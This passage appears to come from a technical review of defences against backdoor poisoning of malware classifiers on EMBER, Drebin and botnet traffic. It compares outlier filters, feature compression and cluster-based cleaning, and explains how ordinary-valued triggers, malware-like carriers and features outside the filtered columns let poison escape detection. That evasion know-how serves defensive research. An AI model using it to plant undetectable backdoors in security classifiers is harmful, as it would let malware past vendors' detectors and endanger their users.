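Tian and colleagues (2023) ran an isolation forest against their own attacks on neural networks, again with default settings. They used the full EMBER vector and their 1,507-column version of Drebin.

| | EMBER | Drebin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean benign files, approximately | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Poisoned files | 30 | 100 |
| Poisons removed | 0 | 0 |
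| Benign files removed | 6,839 | 500 |
| False-removal rate | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy on triggered malware, before → after | 0.018% → 0.016% | 0.045% → 0.052% |
| Overall accuracy, before → after | 99.288% → 99.275% | 98.288% → 98.257% |

The filter's recall of zero rules out anything close to the perfect recall that Severi and colleagues had reported. It does not show that the filter is worse than chance, because there were so few poisons and removals that random deletion at the same rates would also have missed every poison about half the time on EMBER and two-thirds of the time on Drebin.

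Tian and colleagues note this contrast, but their test used far fewer poisoned samples than the earlier one and, on EMBER, 2,351 columns instead of 32.

The number of columns is the more likely cause of the failure on EMBER. Having fewer poisons should, if anything, help an isolation forest, and the full-space forest had already failed against 6,000 poisons in the earlier experiment. The triggers were also similar in kind. Tian and colleagues gave 16 editable features values from sparsely populated regions, which should make the poisons stand out once the filter is restricted to the right columns.

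Tian and colleagues didn't report running the forest on the top 32 features against these 30 poisons, which would be an obvious follow-up. Their 16 features are nearly the same as the 17 that Severi and colleagues used, so a ranking that included enough of one set should include much of the other. Utomo and colleagues later confirmed that a forest on 32 features catches rare-value triggers, but they tested it with 1% of the training set poisoned.

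The Drebin result shows that selecting features isn't enough if too many remain. The 1,507 columns had already been selected for their usefulness to a sparse classifier. With 16 trigger features among them, only about 8% of eight-cut paths would use a trigger feature, not much more than on the full EMBER vector. A binary column also can't hold an extreme value, so a poisoned app can look unusual only in its combination of features.

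Filtering with the forest reduced accuracy only slightly on either dataset. On EMBER, retraining without the 6,839 files raised the error rate from 0.712% to 0.725%. A vendor could run this filter routinely with almost no loss of accuracy, but it would not have helped here.

### Why accuracy can rise when the filter found nothing

On LightGBM, spectral signatures removed rare-value poisons at almost exactly the same rate as random deletion, yet accuracy on triggered malware rose from 59% to 71%. Judged by accuracy alone, the filter would seem to have partly worked.

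One reason is that deleting files at random still lowers the number of poisons. Severi and colleagues measured how that number affects a backdoor in a separate set of attacks, in which the attacker could set any feature. The table shows the average accuracy on triggered malware over five runs with the low-attribution trigger:

| Poisoned files | LightGBM, 4-feature trigger | Neural network, 16-feature trigger |
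| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 56% | 21% |
| 6,000 | 40% | 37% |
| 12,000 | 20% | 54% |

On LightGBM, halving the poison from 6,000 files to 3,000 raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Spectral signatures removed 16% of the poison, which is roughly a quarter of a halving on a log scale, so the expected gain would be about 4 points. The observed gain with the low-attribution trigger was 11 points.

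The filter also changes the balance between the classes, because it deletes only files labelled benign. After the spectral filter, the training set has 255,000 benign files and 300,000 malicious ones. If a file's features fit both classes equally well, a well-calibrated model would give it a 54% probability of being malware instead of 50%. After HDBSCAN in the rare-value attack on LightGBM, the figure would be 60%. Some triggered malware near the decision threshold would therefore count as detected again, even if the model had learned the trigger just as well. The model would also raise more false alarms on benign files, but the mitigation table does not list false alarms.

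How much a filter weakens the backdoor also depends on which poisoned files it removes. In the worked example of a boosted tree, the model learned about the trigger mostly from the minority of poisoned files that otherwise looked like malware. A filter that removed those files would weaken the backdoor more than its recall suggests.

In the table above, the neural network's backdoor got stronger as the number of poisons fell, so removing poisons can help the attack. HDBSCAN seems to have strengthened the attack this way. It removed 42% of the low-attribution poisons from the network's training data, the same rate as random deletion, and accuracy on triggered malware fell from 83% to 59%.

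Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in their own networks and traced it to the choice of files. Adding more poisoned benign files that were typical of their class weakened the backdoor. They suggest that such files make it harder for the model to give the trigger much weight. By contrast, a single poison could reduce accuracy on triggered malware to 0% on EMBER. A filter that removes thousands of typical poisons but misses a few atypical ones could therefore leave the vendor worse off than before filtering.

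This doesn't explain everything either. Accuracy rose by 23 points after spectral signatures removed 15% of the rare-value poisons from the network's training data, whereas a small fall would fit the trend in the table. Part of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. When Utomo and colleagues repeated a rare-value attack on LightGBM three times, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 14.5 points. Severi and colleagues give no spread for their mitigation results, so a change of 10 or 20 points in one row could be mostly noise.

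Accuracy is an especially poor guide for the Combined trigger, because this trigger partly works even on a clean model. In Tian and colleagues' reproduction on an EMBER network, an eight-feature Combined trigger reduced accuracy on triggered malware to 26% without any poisoning. The attacker in that test could set any feature.

A defender can separate these effects by deleting the same number of benign files at random, retraining several times with different seeds, and comparing the results with the filter's. Neither Severi and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report such a control, so for now recall and the false-removal rate are the safer measures of what their filters found.

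## How the choice of trigger changes what the filters find

An isolation forest on 32 EMBER columns can catch every poisoned file or almost none, depending on the trigger. Utomo and colleagues tested how much of this difference comes from the trigger's values by keeping the trigger features the same and changing only the values the attacker gives them.

### Same features, different values

The experiment used 120,000 labelled files from EMBER 2018 and 208,000 files for 64-bit Windows from EMBER2024, with half of each set benign. Utomo and colleagues ranked the features by total absolute SHAP value and kept the highest-ranked ones that an attacker could plausibly change, which left 17 for EMBER 2018 and 19 for EMBER2024. They then poisoned 1% of the training data, trained LightGBM, and repeated each attack three times. They edited feature vectors without building any programs, so some of these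 triggers may be impossible to plant in a working file.

They compared eight ways of choosing trigger values, and three show the range of results: rare values, the common co-occurring values of the Combined strategy from Severi and colleagues (2020), and high-quantile values. High-quantile values lie at the 95th percentile of each feature, so about one file in twenty still reaches them.

Utomo and colleagues also varied the carriers, the benign files that receive the trigger. They either picked carriers at random or used a method from *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) to choose ones that resemble malware. Each cell below gives the attack success rate without filtering, followed by the isolation forest's poison recall.

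| Dataset and carriers | Rare values | Combined | High-quantile values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER 2018, random | 77.7% / 100% | 46.9% / 0.08% | 45.6% / 26.3% |
| EMBER 2018, malware-like | 97.9% / 100% | 86.9% / 0% | 93.7% / 6.3% |
| EMBER2024, random | 15.7% / 100% | 7.2% / 1.2% | 9.7% / 22.8% |
| EMBER2024, malware-like | 99.1% / 100% | 72.3% / 2.6% | 92.7% / 29.1% |

The forest detected all the rare-value poison in all four settings. With malware-like carriers on EMBER 2018, switching from rare to high-quantile values lowered attack success by only four percentage points but reduced the forest's recall from 100% to 6.3%. The Combined strategy lowered attack success by 11 points and reduced recall to zero.

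Some of these averages come from runs that varied widely. The Combined attack on EMBER2024 with malware-like carriers had a standard deviation of 17.5 points across its three runs, and the 6.3% recall had a standard deviation of 5.1 points. This variation is far too small to explain the gap between 100% and the other recall figures.

A trigger that leans towards benign can also be easy to find. One strategy picked values that push the model towards "benign" without requiring them to occur together, and the forest caught about 99% of its poison on both datasets. Another used only benign-leaning values within a set range of frequencies, and the forest still caught 79–90% of its poison. This is probably because the forest responds to where a value lies in a column's range, not to how many files share it. A random cut can separate a value that is far from all the others even if 1% of files share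 it, which makes it fairly frequent.

### What it means to remove 2% of the files

Utomo and colleagues set the isolation forest to treat 2% of the files as anomalies and spectral signatures to remove 2%. Their tables omit how many clean benign files were removed. They also don't specify whether the 1% poisoned and 2% removed are shares of all the files or only the benign ones, so their results give only a range for the false-removal rate.

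If both percentages refer to benign files, the filter removes two files for every poisoned one. It then wrongly removes about 1% of the clean benign files if it catches all the poison, and about 2% if it catches none. If the poison is instead 1% of all files, it makes up 2% of the benign half, and a filter that removes 2% of the benign files can catch all of it only by removing no clean files. If the filter also examined malware, it could remove as much as 4% of the benign class. The false-removal rate is therefore between zero and about 4%.

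Deleting 2% of the files at random would find 2% of the poison on average, on any of these readings. Against the Combined trigger, the forest found less than that on EMBER 2018 and about the same on EMBER2024. Against high-quantile values, it found 3 to 15 times as much poison as random deletion would.

That advantage would be more useful to an analyst than to an automatic filter. If the filter removes two files per poison, a recall of 29% means that about one removed file in seven is poisoned, and an analyst who opened them might notice the pattern. At a recall of 6.3%, about one in 32 is poisoned. Retraining without the removed files would still leave at least 71% of the poison in the training data. Utomo and colleagues do not report attack success after filtering, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor would remain.

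Because the quota is fixed, the number of removals can't be used to detect an attack. The model's ordinary accuracy didn't help either, since it stayed between 97.6% and 98.0% on EMBER 2018 whatever values the attacker chose.

### Spectral signatures and HDBSCAN

The other two filters were also better at finding conspicuous values. The table gives the range of recall across both datasets for malware-like carriers. The "conspicuous" column covers the rare-value and low-attribution triggers. The "ordinary" column covers high-quantile values and a strategy that combines low attribution with values that occur together in benign files.

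| Filter | Recall, conspicuous values | Recall, ordinary values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation forest | 99.7–100% | 1.1–29% |
| Spectral signatures | 59–98% | 0.8–9.8% |
| HDBSCAN | 64–77% | 27–44% |

The spectral result is a large improvement on the 2020 experiment, in which the same method removed 15% of the benign files and did no better than random deletion. Utomo and colleagues removed only 2% of the benign files and caught most of the conspicuous poison. Because they standardised the columns first, their result supports the suspicion that unscaled columns caused the earlier failure. But the datasets, the ranking and the removal quota also differed, so the comparison is not controlled.

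Standardising does little to expose a trigger made of ordinary values. If the 17 trigger columns are independent and normally distributed in clean files, a value at the 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. When 1% of the benign files carry that value in all 17 columns, the variance along the trigger's direction rises from 1 to about 1.4, and at 2% to about 1.8. Two perfectly correlated clean columns have a variance of 2 along their shared direction, which is enough to hide the trigger from a filter that uses only the direction of greatest variance.

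HDBSCAN had a higher recall on ordinary values (27–44%) than the other filters, but it has no fixed removal quota, and the paper does not report how many files it removed. In the 2020 experiment, it discarded 31–46% of the benign files, though the settings were different this time and may have spared more. Without the false-removal rate, we can't tell whether a recall of 44% is better than chance.

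### Rarity and association

An outlier filter looks for files that are unusual among benign files. The classifier instead learns from the share of benign and malicious labels among all files that contain a pattern. A trigger works if benign files with the pattern greatly outnumber malicious ones, even if the pattern is common among benign files.

For example, suppose that a combination of common values occurs in 600 benign files and 600 malicious ones, so it doesn't help the model distinguish them. An attacker adds it to another 1,200 benign files. Now 75% of the files with the combination are benign, and the model can learn to associate it with benign files. A filter examining the benign class finds 1,800 files with the combination, a third of them clean, and no values outside the normal range.

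If no clean file had the combination, every file with it would be benign after poisoning. The association between the combination and the benign label would be stronger, but the poisoned files would also stand out from the rest. This is why hiding a trigger usually makes it less effective. Severi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a tenth of EMBER, again with LightGBM. At 1% poisoning, the Combined trigger had an attack success rate of 9%, compared with 34% for triggers that set each feature separately. At 4% poisoning, the rates were 49% and 99%.

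In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a trigger in image data is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". They also found triggers that nobody had planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". A filter that flagged every such pattern would also flag a lot of clean data.

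Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set contains one more such example. A trigger made of common values could still be strong. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker would have done better to use that feature. They tested their filter on images. On malware data, it might also flag a legitimate pattern that a small group of benign programs depends on, because removing one such program could considerably change the model's output on the others.

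The same trade-off exists in tabular data outside security. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) compares two kinds of trigger value. Values outside a column's observed range cannot be confused with clean data, but the column's most common value is harder to detect. In *CatBack* (2025), spectral signatures failed to detect the poisoned samples in more than 75% of cases, while simpler triggers from earlier work were easier to spot.

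### The benign files that carry the trigger

On EMBER2024, changing the carriers affected the attack more than changing the values. The rare-value trigger succeeded on 15.7% of malware when the carriers were random and on 99.1% when they resembled malware. Utomo and colleagues explain that malware-like files lie closer to the decision boundary, so the model more readily associates the trigger with the benign class. This fits the earlier boosted-tree example, in which a minority of malware-like poisons accounted for most of the gain from splitting on the trigger.

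*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020) had already found that an attack meant to protect one particular piece of malware was stronger when the carriers were the benign files closest to that malware than when they were random.

Tian and colleagues (2023) compared that approach with their own, which selects benign files that a classifier rates as atypical of the benign class. The table gives an EMBER neural network's accuracy on triggered malware, averaged over five runs, with 30 poisoned samples and an eight-feature trigger. The attacker could set any feature.

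| Trigger | No poison | Carriers closest to malware | Atypical carriers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare-value | 100% | 49% | 5% |
| Low-attribution | 100% | 55% | 7% |
| Combined | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| Sparse-region | 100% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

For the rare-value and low-attribution triggers, changing the 30 carriers turned a moderate backdoor into a strong one. With the Combined trigger, less of the triggered malware evaded the network after poisoning with 30 carriers than with no poisoning. With 300 atypical carriers, accuracy fell to 14%, so poisoning did help the attacker once there was enough of it. The sparse-region trigger worked almost perfectly with either kind of carrier.

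The choice of carrier had no such consistent effect on the isolation forest. In Utomo and colleagues' tests, switching from random to malware-like carriers reduced recall on high-quantile values from 26% to 6% on EMBER 2018 but raised it from 23% to 29% on EMBER2024. This may be partly because the trigger overwrites many of the values the filter uses. If all 17 trigger features are among the filter's 32 columns, a poisoned file keeps only 15 of its original values there.

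A defender who tests a filter with random carriers can therefore measure its recall reasonably well but badly underestimate how effective the attack is. On EMBER2024, such a test would suggest that the backdoor mostly fails even without a filter. The classifier needs benign files that resemble malware to learn the boundary between the two, so removing all of them isn't a sensible precaution.

### Triggers outside the filtered columns

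In all these tests, the choice of features favoured the filter. Utomo and colleagues used SHAP to choose the trigger's features and ran the filters on 32 top-ranked features, which probably included much of the trigger. A real attacker might use features that the defender's ranking leaves out.

Severi and colleagues (2024), whose defence also examines only top-ranked features, argue that this is unlikely to work. They cite earlier work on network traffic in which triggers usually failed unless they used features relevant to the classifier.

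Tian and colleagues provide evidence against this for neural networks. Their sparse-region triggers ignore feature importance. With atypical carriers and only four features, 30 poisoned samples on EMBER reduced accuracy on triggered malware to 0.2%, compared with 49–60% for triggers guided by SHAP. On Drebin, 100 poisoned samples reduced it to 7.5%, compared with 54–89% for the SHAP-guided triggers.

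The observation that the Drebin triggers stayed outside the 100 most benign-leaning features comes from a test of MNTD, the whole-model detector. To train MNTD, the defender must guess which features an attacker would use. On EMBER, with 35 candidate features, it ranked a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one about 84% of the time. On Drebin, with more than 900 candidates, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Training it on triggers made from the most benign-leaning features did not help, with a result of 50%.

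This evidence is limited as a test of filters that remove files. A ranking by absolute SHAP value could include features that a ranking of benign-leaning features omits, and Tian and colleagues did not run a filter on either set. Their triggers also transferred poorly from neural networks to LightGBM, where values from sparse regions had no clear advantage over other values. Severi and colleagues' assumption may therefore be safer for boosted trees than for neural networks.

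An attacker could also mix important features with unimportant ones. Severi and colleagues (2024) concede that this could stop poisoned files from clustering in the columns their defence examines. They expect mixing to make the attack less successful, but they did not test it.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly a filter could stop detecting the trigger. The assumptions are a filter on 32 columns, a benign class in which 2% of samples are poisoned, and trigger values 10 standard deviations from the mean in otherwise unrelated columns.

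| Trigger features among the 32 columns | Chance that eight random cuts use one | Variance along the trigger's direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 99.8% | 11.6 |
| 8 | 90% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 66% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 22% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0% | no trace |

Spectral signatures stop detecting the trigger sooner than an isolation forest does, because they depend on several columns moving together. With four trigger features among the 32, a group of four perfectly correlated clean columns can outweigh the trigger. An isolation forest can still use a single extreme column, although that column's effect on the average path length shrinks as fewer trees split on it. With no trigger features among the columns, only the choice of carriers could distinguish the poisoned files from clean ones.

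A defender can measure this loss by planting test triggers in a copy of the training data and moving their features out of the filtered columns a few at a time. Each version also needs an unfiltered run to show whether the attack still works. If attack success falls as quickly as recall, the ranking is a reasonable guide to where a trigger must be. If recall falls first, an attacker can avoid the filter while keeping most of the attack's success. The test triggers should include combinations of common values as well as rare values, since a filter may miss the combinations even when it has all the right columns.

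On EMBER, the defender can filter on the columns that an attacker can edit instead of ranking columns by importance. Tian and colleagues counted 35 columns that an attacker can change directly, and judged that 16 of these can be controlled well in a working file. If a 16-feature trigger lies within those 35 columns, about 99% of eight-cut paths would use at least one trigger feature, regardless of its importance to the model. The list of editable columns would need updating, since a more capable attacker might learn to control others.

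Drebin has no such short list, because an attacker can edit every feature in it. Even a trigger limited to app component names could use any of the 953 such columns in Tian and colleagues' reduced dataset. If 16 of those columns were trigger features, only about 13% of paths with eight cuts would use at least one of them.

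## Changing the features or grouping samples before filtering

A filter that examines only EMBER's editable columns still has to handle long tails, natural groups of programs and triggers made of common values. Researchers have tried to solve these problems either by rewriting the features so that no single value is rare or by sorting the benign files into groups and evaluating each group as a whole.

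### Compressing rare values

Tian and colleagues (2023) call their version of the first repair subspace compression. On EMBER it has three steps:

1. Cap the extremes. For each column, find the first and third quartiles, *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>3</sub>, and the distance between them, IQR. Pull any value above *Q*<sub>3</sub> + 3 × IQR down to that limit, and raise any value below *Q*<sub>1</sub> − 3 × IQR to that one.
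2. Bin the columns that have a huge number of distinct values, such as the byte histogram. Divide each column's range into 100 equal segments and treat all the values in a segment as the same.
3. Merge the sparse segments. If a segment holds less than a chosen share of the files, such as 8%, combine it with whichever neighbour has the more similar mix of benign and malicious labels.

Most files have only a handful of writable sections, but a few have dozens. After capping, the values in this column run from 0 to 5, which is what quartiles of 1 and 2 would produce (2 + 3 × 1 = 5). Merging then removes the value 5. Because each remaining value must have a share of at least 8%, no column can keep more than 12 distinct values.

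Capping can also erase the information in a column. If a column is zero for nearly every file, both quartiles are zero, so the limits are zero too and every file ends up with the same value. This stops the column from carrying a trigger, but also makes it useless to the classifier. Tian and colleagues (2025) reported losing 73% of the sparse features this way.

Drebin's features are binary, so their values can't be capped or merged. Tian and colleagues (2023) instead dropped features found in fewer than 1% of the training apps, which left 968.

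Compression should both help and hurt an outlier filter. A yes/no value that 8% of files share has a standardised size of only 3.4, whereas a value found in a single file can reach several hundred. Compression therefore removes many of the clean outliers that hid the poison, but it also removes the poison's own extreme values. Only the combination of values is left to distinguish the poison, since sixteen values that are each fairly common may still never occur together in a clean file.

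### What compression does to the attack

With the minimum share set at 8%, the EMBER network kept an accuracy of 99.2%. Its false alarms rose by about half, from 0.48% to 0.74% of benign files.

Compressing the features made backdoors much harder to plant. Thirty poisoned files had been enough to let nearly all triggered malware through on the original features. After compression, small numbers of poisoned files had no such effect, and the network still detected 41% of triggered malware when there were 2,000 of them. It detected 30% even when Tian and colleagues poisoned, by their count, more than 15% of the training samples. These attackers knew about the compression, could carefully edit any feature, and prepared their poison on a compressed copy of the test set.

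A higher minimum share was not always safer, since the network did worse against the backdoor at 16% than at 8%. Tian and colleagues traced this to the carriers, the benign files that looked atypical in the attacker's data, which by coincidence were also more atypical in the victim's. Small differences between thresholds may therefore be weak evidence about the compression itself.

On Drebin the improvement was modest. After dropping the rare features, 300 poisoned apps still reduced accuracy on triggered malware to 4.3%.

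### The filters after compression

Tian and colleagues then reran the isolation forest and activation clustering with 2,000 poisoned samples on EMBER and 300 on Drebin. The rates below are based on an assumed 300,000 clean benign files for EMBER and 120,000 for Drebin.

| Dataset and filter | Poisons removed | Benign files removed | Poison recall | False-removal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
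| EMBER, isolation forest | 1,862 | 206,043 | 93% | 69% |
| EMBER, activation clustering | 6 | 14,878 | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Drebin, isolation forest | 53 | 5,271 | 18% | 4.4% |
| Drebin, activation clustering | 63 | 56,055 | 21% | 47% |

The forest's 93% recall on EMBER overstates how well it singled out the poisons, because it deleted 69% of the benign files. Deleting the same share at random would have removed about 1,370 of the 2,000 poisons.

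The forest did better than that, so its scores carried some information. A clean file was about four and a half times as likely as a poisoned one to survive the filter, and the poisoned share of the benign class fell from 0.66% to 0.15%. The remaining 138 poisons probably did little harm, because compression had already raised the number of poisons a backdoor needs to work. Accuracy on triggered malware rose from 41% to 96%.

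But overall accuracy fell from 99.2% to 88.1%, so the error rate rose almost fifteenfold. Half of EMBER's test files are benign. If nearly all the new errors were false alarms, the network would have flagged about 23% of the benign files, which is too many for a commercial product. After filtering, the training set had about 94,000 benign files and 300,000 malicious ones. This imbalance also makes the result on triggered malware look better, because a well-calibrated model would give a file that fits both classes equally well a 76% chance of being malware.

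The forest deleted far more files after compression than the 6,839 it had removed before, so it can't have been removing a fixed share. The usual alternative, and the current default in scikit-learn, is to remove every file whose anomaly score exceeds 0.5, which means an average path shorter than about 10.2 cuts. In long-tailed data, many cuts separate only a few extreme files from the rest, so ordinary files need longer paths. Compression removes the tails, so cuts divide the files more evenly and ordinary files' paths get shorter. If every cut split its files exactly in half, each file would need eight cuts and score 0.58, and the filter would delete the entire class.

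This explanation is an inference, but it suggests that the threshold caused part of the problem. A defender could instead remove only the highest-scoring 2% of files. The published counts are for a single threshold, so we can't tell from them how much poison this would catch.

On Drebin's compressed features, the forest removed poisoned apps at four times the rate of clean ones, whereas it had found none on the uncompressed features. Dropping the rare strings may have helped, since a one-off component name could no longer give a clean app a short path, but this test also used three times as much poison. About 1 in 100 of the removed apps was poisoned, and the retrained network still missed 86% of triggered malware.

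Activation clustering did worse than random deletion on both datasets. On EMBER, deleting 5% of the benign files at random would have removed about 99 poisoned ones, but the filter removed six. On Drebin, it discarded nearly half the clean apps but only a fifth of the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the class went up.

The accuracies listed for that last case are probably wrong. Tian and colleagues report 98.285% overall and 0.038% on triggered malware, the same figures as in their table for uncompressed data. In that experiment, the network had different features and a third as much poison, and the filter removed only six benign apps. Both accuracies are unlikely to have stayed the same to three decimal places when the filter deleted 56,055 apps. The most likely cause is a copying error, in which case the effect of this filter on the compressed Drebin network is unknown.

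Compression helped a different kind of defence more. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that makes a model assign almost any input to one class, since such a change may be the trigger. On the original EMBER features it flagged 37 features, none of which belonged to the 16-feature trigger. On the compressed features it flagged nine, six of which did belong. Tian and colleagues put those nine values into 6,000 pieces of malware and continued training the network on 60,000 clean files, including the altered malware. Accuracy on triggered malware rose to 97%, and overall accuracy stayed at 98.7%. The same training without the recovered values did not remove the backdoor.

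That repair needs a large set of files the vendor trusts, and it leaves the poison in the training data. A vendor could also look up the benign files that share the recovered values, which would give an analyst a much shorter list than the forest's 206,043.

### Compression that keeps the rare features

By 2025, Tian and colleagues considered the lost columns the main defect of their first method. Their second version keeps those columns in two ways. When a column's quartiles are equal, the method turns the column into a yes/no feature, with 0 for the most common value and 1 for everything else. When a value is still too rare after merging, the method bundles it with a rare value from another column.

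Suppose 5% of files have an unusual value in column A and 9% have the rarest value in column B. If few files have both, the method can merge the columns and give both groups the same value, which about 14% of files then share. It chooses the pair of columns with the fewest conflicts, meaning files that are unusual in both.

The second part of the defence changes the training. For each training file, the procedure picks between 1% and 15% of the features at random and overwrites them with other values from the same columns, choosing the rarest values most often. The label stays the same, and the network trains on both the original and the altered copy. Tian and colleagues call this density boosting. It works against a backdoor because the altered copies include malware, so a rare value that previously appeared only in poisoned benign files now appears in malicious ones too. A rare-value trigger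 depends on the network not seeing such counterexamples.

Tian and colleagues tested this defence on EMBER files collected in 2017, using the 2,381-column vector. With 1% of the benign files poisoned, the attack success rate of a sparse-region trigger fell from 99.99% to 23.71%. The poisoned files stayed in the training set, but the network learned less from them. Because nothing was filtered, there is no recall or false-removal rate to report.

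| Neural network on the 2017 EMBER files | F1 score | False alarms | Missed malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original features | 99.30% | 0.44% | 0.96% |
| 2023 compression | 99.23% | 0.40% | 1.15% |
| 2025 compression | 99.46% | 0.36% | 0.72% |
| 2025 compression with density boosting | 99.49% | 0.38% | 0.64% |

The F1 score combines the share of malware that a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct. This defence made the network slightly more accurate, though a vendor would normally expect a defence to reduce accuracy.

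The defense was less effective at 10% poisoning, where the attack success rate rose back to 50%. Tian and colleagues also tested attackers who could set any feature, at 1% poisoning. The sparse-region trigger succeeded on 35% of malware with 16 features and 94% with 128. A Combined trigger succeeded on 47% with 16 features and nearly 100% with 128. The larger triggers relied on hashed columns, which an attacker can't easily control one at a time in a real file, so their results are closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice.

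### Grouping the files before judging them

Compression tries to take away the trigger's rarity. Severi and colleagues (2024) made use of something a trigger can't easily do without, which is that many poisoned files share it. Their defence has four stages:

1. Train a small decision tree and use it to rank the features by how well they separate the classes. Keep only the top few, which on EMBER meant 16.
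2. Cluster the benign files on those features with OPTICS, an algorithm that starts from densely packed points and grows clusters outward from them. It does not need to know the number of clusters in advance, and it allows some to be denser than others.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean. Train a model on that cluster and all the malware, then measure the model's average loss, or prediction error, on every other cluster. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set, retrain, and repeat.
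4. Stop at some point and treat the clusters that remain as suspicious.

Severi and colleagues added 5% of the clusters in each round and usually stopped at 80%, which takes about 16 rounds. They consider this much retraining acceptable because they retrained only small models. The method needs no trusted files. It also needs no hidden layer, so a vendor can use it with boosted trees.

The scoring resembles the reclassification test in activation clustering, which clean-label poison should pass. The iterative version has a better chance of catching the poison because it only ranks the clusters, so the poison doesn't have to be misclassified. Also, in the early rounds, the model has been trained on all the malware but only part of the benign class, so benign files unlike the accepted ones tend to have a high loss. Poisoned files with an unfamiliar combination of values should therefore rank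 near the bottom.

Some legitimate programs will also end up in the last clusters, because unusual benign software differs from what the model has learned. A vendor that discards the last fifth of the clusters therefore loses any rare but valid patterns they contain. Patching instead keeps the suspicious files but overwrites their most important features with values drawn from the accepted files. Any trigger feature that isn't overwritten remains in the data.

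### Results on EMBER

Severi and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a tenth of EMBER with 4% of the data poisoned. Against a trigger that sets each feature separately, the attack success rate fell from 98.67% to 6.22%. Against the Combined trigger, it fell from 49.04% to 1.45% when they used the clusters' losses to decide what to remove.

The second result matters more. The isolation forest had caught rare-value triggers on selected columns but had done no better than chance against Combined triggers, because their values are ordinary. Density-based grouping doesn't require extreme values. If thousands of files share values for many of the 16 features, they form a dense group wherever they lie in the data.

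HDBSCAN, which also looks for dense groups, had removed only about a quarter of the Combined poison in 2020. The two experiments differ in the number of columns, the amount of poison and the minimum cluster size, so we can't tell which change made the difference. The rule for judging clusters is a plausible cause, because tight natural groups of benign programs can also have high silhouette scores. The loss depends on the malware labels, which none of the three original filters uses on correctly labelled poison.

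With the defence, the model wrongly flagged about 2% of benign files. The nearest undefended figure is the 1.12% that Tian and colleagues (2023) measured for a clean LightGBM model on the full dataset. This comparison suggests that the defence nearly doubled the false alarms, but some of the increase may come from training on only a tenth of the files. Patching, which is meant to reduce false alarms, often failed to stop the attack on EMBER.

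### Recall on network traffic

A low attack success rate doesn't show how many poisoned samples the method removed. Severi and colleagues report the share removed in a shorter version of the paper that covers only network traffic. The task is to recognise the Neris botnet from statistics on 30-second windows of connections. They reduced about 1,100 features to four and stopped once 80% of the clusters were in the clean set. Their results cover poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%.

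| Model and trigger | Poisons left in the clean set | F1 score | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, full trigger | 0–2.7% | 86–97% | 0.02–0.21% |
| Neural network, full trigger | 11–32% | 46–65% | 0.8–1.6% |
| Boosted trees, generated trigger | 31–65% | 89–93% | 0.07–0.18% |

The full trigger copies a block of connections into the poisoned windows regardless of what normal traffic looks like. For boosted trees, the method removed at least 97% of these windows at every poisoning rate. The generated trigger comes from a statistical model of how traffic features depend on one another, so it is the closest counterpart to the Combined trigger. At the highest poisoning rate, about two-thirds of the windows poisoned with the generated trigger stayed in the clean set. This trigger is also a weaker attack, so the backdoor had limited success even with many poisoned windows left.

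Ordinary-looking triggers therefore remain harder to remove, even for a method that doesn't look for outliers. This is a reason for caution about the 1.45% on EMBER. A model can resist a trigger while much of the poison is still in its training data, and if a vendor reuses that data to train a different model, the new model may not resist the trigger.

The neural network did much worse, with an F1 score of at most 65%. The results table doesn't give the network's F1 score without the defense, so some of that weakness may predate the filtering.

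Patching worked better here than on EMBER. With boosted trees and the full trigger, discarding the suspicious clusters reduced attack success from 51–88% to at most 6.5%, and patching reduced it to at most 11%. Patching had a lower false-alarm rate than discarding at four of the five poisoning rates, and its rate was only 0.01 percentage points higher at the fifth.

### Hidden-layer filters on the same traffic

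Severi and colleagues also ran spectral signatures and activation clustering on the hidden layer of a small, fully connected network trained on this traffic. The data are a table of hand-built features with clean-label poison, though they describe traffic rather than malware files. The experiment covers two cases that the tests on malware networks had left open: spectral signatures on a learned representation, and activation clustering with a large amount of poison.

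Spectral signatures performed almost exactly at chance. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the 1,000 highest-scoring samples included 4.8 poisons on average, compared with about five expected in 1,000 random samples. With 5% poisoned, the highest-scoring samples included 54, compared with about 50 expected at random.

SPECTRE, a later variant, adds outlier-resistant rescaling. With 5% of samples poisoned, it found 32 poisons among the 400 samples it ranked most suspicious, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This improvement is too small to be useful, since more than 7,000 poisons were present. SPECTRE also often failed to finish when it had to remove more samples.

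Activation clustering did not identify the poison at any rate from 0.1% to 5%. Its suspicious clusters contained only 20 to 100 samples, and its smaller cluster on Drebin was similarly small, with six apps. A shortage of poison can't explain this failure by itself, because *k*-means needs a gap of only about 3.7 standard deviations at 5% poisoning by the earlier estimate, compared with 80 for the 30 poisons on EMBER.

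Severi and colleagues suggest that small, fully connected networks produce representations with a different structure from those of image networks. The same paper also repeats the claim that the filters fail because they operate outside the model's representation space. That claim is less well supported, because the filters failed here even though they operated inside that space.

### How an attacker might respond to grouping

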